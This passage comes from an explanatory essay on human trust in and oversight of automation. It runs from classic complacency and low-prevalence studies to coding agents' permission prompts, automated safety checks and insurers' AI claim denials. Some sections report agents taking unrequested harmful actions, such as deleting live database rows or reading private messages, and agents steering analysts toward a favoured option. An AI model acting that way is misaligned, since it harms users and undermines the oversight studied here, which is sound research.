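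Most of this is sensible, because a tool that has proved reliable needs less checking than an unknown one. The problem comes at the last step, when her evidence of the program's reliability starts to depend on how hard she looks for its mistakes.

### Trust, self-confidence and the choice to rely

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the early 1990s, when Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or through automatic controllers. They proposed that an operator's choice depends on her trust in the controller and her confidence in her own ability to do the job by hand. An operator who rates her trust at seven out of ten and her self-confidence at nine will probably work by hand.

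Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this idea in the same kind of plant. A model that combined the two ratings with each person's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used three controllers. In another of Lee's experiments, operators more often monitored the controllers they distrusted, which is direct evidence that trust affects how often people check automation.

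Self-confidence helps explain why two officials with the same opinion of a program may rely on it to different degrees. An official who has decided claims alone for twenty years can compare the recommendation with her own judgment, while a newcomer may not be able to. Even the experienced official may become less confident as she loses practice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another study cited there, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

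Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a tool when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject a good tool, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers.

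Trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still lead to poor checking. Suppose the benefits program is right on 99% of claims from people with steady wages and 80% of claims from people with irregular hours. An official who trusts it equally on both will check the irregular claims too little and the steady ones too much. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in a tool's ability produce only small differences in trust.

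### A rule for how trust changes

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) turns the process into arithmetic. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two running totals. If *S* is the total for successes and *F* the total for failures, average trust is

trust = *S* / (*S* + *F*).

Each success adds a fixed amount to *S*, and each failure adds a fixed and usually larger amount to *F*. Suppose an official starts with both totals at 2, so her trust is 0.5. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 5, her trust after 16 correct recommendations is 18/20, or 0.9. One mistake then reduces it to 18/25, or 0.72, and it takes 45 correct recommendations in a row to bring it back to 0.9.

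People's ratings follow roughly this pattern. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 60-trial experiment in which trust rose mildly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. It also notes that an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same automation. The rule reproduces this settling because one more result makes little difference to a large total.

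The level at which trust settles depends on how many mistakes the official sees. If the program is right on 95% of claims and she notices every error, each 100 claims add 95 to *S* and 25 to *F*, so her trust approaches 95/120, or 0.79. If she instead reads only one file in five and assumes that the others were fine because nobody complained, she finds one error in 100 claims and counts 99 successes. Her trust then approaches 99/104, or 0.95, although the program is no more accurate than before.

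This would not happen if she counted only the files she had read. In 20 files she would find 19 correct recommendations and one error, and 19/24 is again 0.79. Her trust rises only because she counts a recommendation as correct when nobody complains. That mistake is easy to make in an office where wrongly refused claimants may never complain.

Lee and See describe a similar loop, in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust can also sustain itself, because an operator who distrusts a controller leaves it switched off and never sees it work well. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on a machine completely and another to avoid it.

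### What the rule leaves out

The order of a tool's successes and failures affects how much people trust it, even when the totals are the same. Lee and See report that people trust a tool more when it starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and improves. Users may therefore keep trusting a program that worked well in its first months even after it no longer deserves that trust.

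The rule also treats all failures alike. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. For example, an official can work around a program that always misreads student grants, but she has more reason to give up on one that makes smaller mistakes at random.

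Trust does not always adjust at once. Lee and See describe a fault's effect on trust as largest immediately, with a remaining effect that fades over time. People may also trust a tool before they have used it, because someone has told them what it is for or colleagues speak well of it.

The rule's most serious omission for an office may be workload. It describes what an official believes about the program, but her other work also affects whether she opens the next file.

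### Watching four dials while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how other work affects people's monitoring of an automatic system in two experiments with 40 people. Participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while the system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

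*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on this work, describes the task given to 24 adults. In every ten minutes, 16 malfunctions occurred on four dials. If the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

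For some participants the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) throughout. For the others it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. At first both groups caught the malfunctions the automation missed about equally well, but from the second ten-minute block onwards the group with changing reliability did significantly better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low.

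The 1993 experiments also included a condition in which people only had to watch the system. They detected failures very efficiently in that condition, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Since they evidently could spot a failure, the other two tasks must have made them miss more failures when they did all three.

One result doesn't fit the simple account of growing trust. People whose automation caught a constant 56% of malfunctions did about as badly as those whose automation caught a constant 87.5%, although a system that misses seven faults every ten minutes gives people little reason to trust it. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who keep meeting a machine in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. If so, people can stop scrutinizing a tool because it is consistent, even if it performs poorly. But this comparison involved only part of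 a group of 24, so it could have missed a real difference between the two reliability levels.

The experimenters may also have contributed to the missed failures by telling participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they added that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Some of the misses may therefore reflect obedience more than misplaced trust. Many offices also give mixed instructions, telling staff both to check every case and to clear the queue.

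For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automation and changed nothing else. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group. Officials may likewise not return to careful checking straight away when their office's program suddenly fails.

Later experiments, which Lee and See summarise, had the same result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Lee and See also give Moray's counterargument that missing a failure doesn't by itself prove complacency, because an operator may miss some failures even when she divides her attention in the best way, given how much time and effort it takes to look and how likely a failure is.

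*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also finds that automation bias occurs among experts and in teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second official reading the same screen may therefore add less protection than a manager would expect.

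### Why people miss rare errors

As a tool improves, each of its mistakes becomes harder for a person to catch, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when experimenters changed only how often targets appeared. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

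Caruso and colleagues report that when targets become rare, people searching for them can still tell them apart from other things about as well as before. The main change is in how much evidence people need before they report a target. According to a leading account, they also give up each search sooner.

A newer explanation is that people stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in half of the searches for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the difference. However, this was only one study, and it relied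 on people's reports of their own mind wandering.

The effect may be weaker in an office than in these laboratories. Several studies cited by Caruso and colleagues found it mainly when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and officials seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people widened their idea of what counted as a target as targets became rarer. Yet Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found the effect. Checking a file for a faulty recommendation takes reasoning as well as looking, so the laboratory miss rates don't apply directly to office work.

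Some of the growth in reliance would be sensible even in a perfectly attentive official. Suppose the file contains an inconsistent date in 60% of cases where the tool's recommendation is wrong and 5% of cases where it is correct. If the tool makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases, an inconsistent date appears in 1,200 wrong cases and 400 correct ones, so three in four enquiries about a date uncover an error. If the tool makes only 200 errors, an inconsistent date appears in 120 wrong cases and 490 correct ones, so only about one enquiry in five uncovers an error. An inconsistent date is then much weaker evidence of an error, and an official who has learned this from experience may stop making enquiries.

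### Fewer errors with much weaker checking

Suppose officials catch 60% of the older tool's errors but only 20% of the better tool's. For simplicity, assume they handle every file and never overturn a correct recommendation.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share that officials catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 1,200 | 40 |
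| Errors that take effect | 800 | 160 |
| Files handled for each error caught | About 8 | 250 |

Review has almost stopped working, but only a fifth as many people receive a wrong decision. Even if the officials caught nothing, 200 errors would get through with the better tool, compared with 800 with the older one. Someone who judged the office only by its falling catch rate would wrongly conclude that its decisions had got worse.

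Still, if officials had kept catching 60% of errors, only 80 would have taken effect instead of 160. Whether preventing the other 80 is worth the extra checking depends on how much harm each one does. The office might reasonably accept errors that delay a parking permit, but it probably should not accept errors that take away a family's housing support.

The assumption that officials never overturn a correct recommendation also matters more with the better tool. Officials reviewing the older tool's recommendations could wrongly overturn several hundred correct ones and still reduce total errors. They prevent only 40 errors with the better tool, so 41 mistaken overrides would leave the office with more errors than if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

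The office is also badly prepared for the tool to get worse. Suppose a change in the benefit rules pushes the better tool back up to 2,000 errors, and officials still catch only 20% of them. Then 1,600 errors take effect, twice as many as when the office used the older tool and checked it properly. The officials would probably become more careful once they noticed, but that may take a while because they read so few files closely.

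### People who abandon a tool

Some people refuse to use a tool because it is imperfect, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. The best-known study of it is by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). As Barot (2024) recounts in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, participants in several forecasting tasks could choose between an algorithm's predictions and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer the person, even though human forecasts had up to twice the error rate. Many did so even after seeing that the algorithm performed better on average.

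The updating rule allows for both this result and reliance that grows with experience. A failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it, so the effect of experience depends on how many of the tool's mistakes people see. Those who see every mistake may give up on a good tool. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm fail, but an official who refuses a claim on bad advice often never learns that the advice was bad. She sees a long run of apparent successes, even if the error rate is the same. Virginia's judges, who came to rely less on their risk score, may have been in between, since they could learn of some errors when defendants returned to court after reoffending.

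Familiarity with the technology can also make people more sceptical. Barot describes a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, sometimes with a recommendation and brief justification from a machine-learning system. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations less often, whether they were right or wrong, so they distrusted the system's advice in general rather than picking out the bad recommendations.

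Overall, the clinicians decided about as well with the system's recommendations as without them, and less well than the system did alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who decided alone. The study therefore found automation bias among the clinicians, although the more knowledgeable ones were wary of the tool.

What people think of a tool can also differ from how they use it. Barot reports another 2021 experiment, in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues asked doctors to rate diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors gave lower ratings to advice with the AI label, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Asking these doctors how much they trusted AI advice would have been a misleading way to measure how much they relied on it.

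### Cadets and the public

The clearest sign that some groups resist bad advice better than others comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

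In the easier trials with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not completely remove the effect of the cadets' greater skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

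Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at about the same high rate, 44.4% and 45.1% respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the number of trials used to calculate these percentages almost equals the total number of easier trials with an algorithm. The percentages therefore seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, which would greatly exaggerate people's aversion to the algorithm's advice.

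The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or algorithm, had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Lee and See recommend adjusting reliance to a tool's record, although in this experiment the "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest.

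These results don't overturn Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they still followed some wrong advice. They also had a single task and made only ten decisions, whereas complacency appears when people have other work and have got used to the tool.

### What reviews of AI tools conclude

Recent reviews find no general tendency to trust AI too much or too little. Barot, who surveyed the research for France's data protection authority, found that reactions vary. In some studies people accept a system's suggestions too readily, and in others they reject good ones. A person's expertise and the time available both affect how they respond.

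The 1993 finding about constant reliability has held up in later work. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review of AI tools by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make people verify the output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

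Much less is known about how reliance on AI tools changes over months of ordinary work. The clinicians and the cadets made too few decisions for habits to form, and the cases were invented. Records of how programmers answer a coding agent's approval prompts are more useful because they can cover thousands of real decisions by the same people.

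## Coding agents: how approval gave way to automatic action

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and can act on the programmer's computer, for example by editing files or running commands. If a programmer asks one to fix a payment page, it may read thirty files, change four and run the tests. Before some of these steps, it may show a permission prompt, which describes the next action and asks the programmer to allow or refuse it. If nobody answers, the agent does not take the action, as at level 5 of the 1978 list.

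Checking a coding agent's finished code can't replace checking its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file of passwords, without leaving any trace in the code.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval before every file change and command unless the user changed its settings, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company began replacing these prompts with an automatic system. It had already measured how people used the prompts, so this is a rare case of a rise in the level of automation with figures available.

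### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

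Anthropic concludes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

This may be right, but two rising averages do not show that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more. The automatic approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the settings, and that experienced users may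 interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Interrupting is also a poor replacement for approval when an action is irreversible. A programmer who sees a deletion scroll past can stop the next command, but the files are already gone. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruptions like these improve the result, but they may do little to prevent sudden damage.

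Programmers can test an agent's code before they release it, but a benefits official has no test that shows whether a refusal was right. Anthropic expects the change in supervision to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described the problem in March and reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts, and rejected 39% of them.

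Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate, like a low override rate, does not prove that people were careless. To find out whether people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which part of their behaviour the firm was measuring. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check that can block an agent's actions.

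The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so readers can calculate how often both caught a command and how often neither did.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

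Requiring both the check and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People who saw fewer routine prompts might have stopped more of the commands that the check let through.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue and resembles the way people miss rare targets in searches. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest all along.

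Fatigue also can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, because about five in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

### The new default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, commands that used to wait for the programmer's approval run unless an automated check blocks them. On the scale of user roles for agents, this moves the programmer from approver towards observer.

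Business customers who were on the Enterprise plan or used Claude Code through Anthropic's API at first had to turn on auto mode themselves, which gave their administrators time to review it. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code, and this default is no longer limited to certain plans.

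Users can still switch back to manual approval, which the guide recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. In its August announcement, Anthropic also advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users had abandoned approval prompts before Anthropic did. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The stated level of automation was approval by a person, but the actual level was often much higher. Anthropic then raised the stated level closer to how people were using the tool.

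Auto mode would add a safeguard for someone who had been working without approval prompts. But users who had already chosen a starting mode kept it unless they agreed to switch, so the new default may not have reached some of the people who would benefit most.

### Whether the prompt had to go

Anthropic's experiment gives a good reason to stop relying on these prompts, at least as people were using them. It is weaker evidence that people cannot review an agent's actions, partly because the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose customer database is at risk might check more carefully.

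Wu and colleagues asked 203 programmers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other sensitive files. About 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote seemed little more careful about actions, since 61% of them said the same.

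Among programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because these figures are self-reported, they don't show how many dangerous commands programmers would stop in their own work.

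Anthropic has some evidence from real work, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their most sensitive work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

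Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if agents work longer without stopping. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of some of the company's security results.

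### What the prompts let people see

Uninformative approval prompts may be one cause of weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative; some cases involved both. The uninformative prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and even a careful programmer could not spot the danger from the prompt alone.

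In the survey by Wu and colleagues, programmers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. The diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or people who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

People did much better with plain-language prompts in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt explained the action in ordinary words, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

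People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and people decided on the other ten. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group, who wrote permission rules in advance, did worse than both.

These rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the wording of the prompts may not explain the difference. More than a third of Yan's actions were unrequested, so people had good reason to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. The tasks also differed, since judging whether anyone asked for a lounge pass takes no technical knowledge. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably more careful, but 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

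A company could instead ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with them, though some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a problem with it. The agent may still influence how people judge these larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts worked with agents that had been randomly assigned an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

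### Trust, habit and deadlines

In February Anthropic described the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found other reasons as well. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Trust played a part, as about 32% of the 107 people watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, much as operators do with other automation. But some interviewees described habit. One had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

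About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully, and 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the paid testers' performance. People may overestimate their own care, or they may be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment.

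Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as proof that users want a system to make the same decision for them in future. The warning also applies to a company choosing a default. A programmer who clicks "allow" a hundred times may trust the agent, or may simply be behind schedule. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything. A clearer prompt would probably have made little difference in that case.

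## How time pressure, blame and lost skill wear down discretion

Officials and doctors may follow a recommendation they doubt because they don't have time to depart from it, or because they expect to be blamed if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong. After some years of this, they may also lose the skill to tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

### When an override is worth the trouble

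Suppose an official at the benefits office has read a claim and thinks there is a chance *q* that the program's recommendation is wrong. Correcting a wrong recommendation is worth *B* to her. An override takes time worth *t*, because she has to write a justification and perhaps talk to her supervisor. If the override proves mistaken, she also suffers *K*, the extra blame beyond what she would get for a mistake she made by following the program. Overriding is the better choice for her when

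*q* × *B* > *t* + (1 − *q*) × *K*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*t* + *K*) / (*B* + *K*).

| Her situation, with *B* = 10 | *t* | *K* | She overrides only if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, no extra blame | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Little time, no extra blame | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Enough time, extra blame | 1 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Little time, extra blame | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |

Trust affects this calculation only through *q*. An official who puts the chance of a mistake at 40% has little trust in the recommendation, yet she follows it in every row except the top one. A manager who looked only at her overrides would think she trusted the program.

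*B* is a correction's value to the official, which may be much less than its value to the claimant. A family about to lose its housing support has far more at stake than an official who will never meet them. Even conscientious staff can therefore override the tool less often than claimants would want.

The inequality also applies only if she has already read the file. If the program is wrong on 5% of claims and reading a file always reveals the mistake, she gains an average of 0.05 × (10 − 1), or 0.45, per file she opens. She has reason to open a file only if the effort of reading it is less than that. A backlog makes both reading and overriding harder, so a busy official may never form an opinion about the claim in front of her.

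No one makes this calculation at work, and some people override the tool out of duty, whatever the consequences for themselves. But the calculation distinguishes pressures that look the same in an office's statistics.

### Time: the allegations about Cigna

The most extreme allegations about lack of time concern the American health insurer Cigna and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject claims in bulk, and patients sued. The patients allege that each rejection took 1.2 seconds on average and that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

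At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 rejections take 20 hours. A doctor who did nothing else in a 160-hour working month would have less than ten seconds for each. At five minutes per file, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. If the allegations are true, the doctor's opinion of PxDx hardly mattered, because nobody could have reviewed that many claims individually.

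The rejections may have been correct despite their speed, since confirming a simple mismatch between a procedure and a diagnosis may need little judgement. The patients argue, in part, that Cigna led customers to expect an individual assessment. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would give an insurer little financial reason to allow its doctors more time. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports Cigna's response that the patients have pleaded no facts showing an unlawful scheme.

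No trial has tested these allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but found that the patients had not alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits. He allowed them to try again. According to Courthouse News, he also dismissed three patients from the case because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A joint filing that month in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

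### Blame: the allegations about UnitedHealth

A second American insurer, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit whose allegations are more relevant to blame. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool, nH Predict, that compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients to estimate how much more care the patient will need. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to the government's Medicare cover.

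*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article critical of insurers, recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average across many patients, staff could have made exceptions, but only if longer and shorter stays roughly cancelled out.

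The patients allege that staff had to follow the tool or risk losing their jobs. Such a penalty is harsher than *K*, because it applies even when the override is right. If every override brings the official a penalty *P*, she overrides only when *q* × *B* > *t* + *P*. With *B* and *P* both at 10 and *t* at 1, *q* would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible, so she would follow the tool even if she were certain it was wrong.

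UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the company's health services division, calls the tool a guide and says coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. At that stage he had to treat the patients' allegations as true. The court's *Order* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it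 evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. Those records could show whether the alleged penalty existed.

News reports and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and that by the complaint's estimate only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which provide almost no evidence about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

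The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the same question in a 2024 report. At UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, the refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company says the Senate report mischaracterises its practices. The starting year was also unusual, because some insurers suspended their approval requirements in parts of the country during the pandemic, according to the Senate report.

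In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations, a more cautious claim than the lawsuit makes. The letter also cites government inspectors' finding that the company reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. That suggests many of the original denials were wrong, but it doesn't show why the reviewers made them.

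The letter also includes a high refusal rate that the tool apparently did not cause. UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. According to the company's evidence, which the Minnesota court accepted in its 2026 order, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

### How much extra blame a departure brings

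A rule like the Home Office's, which requires reasons only for departing from the tool's recommendation, raises both *t* and *K*. In Kentucky, judges could give a reason just two words long, so blame probably mattered more there than time.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this blame in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Members of the public acted as jurors in a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, compared with 50% when the tool had also missed the bleed.

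Some of that difference is fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more reason to look again. The jurors were deciding an imaginary case, so the study can't show whether real radiologists change their readings to protect themselves. But it suggests that someone who makes a mistake while following a tool's advice can expect more sympathy than someone who makes the same mistake against it.

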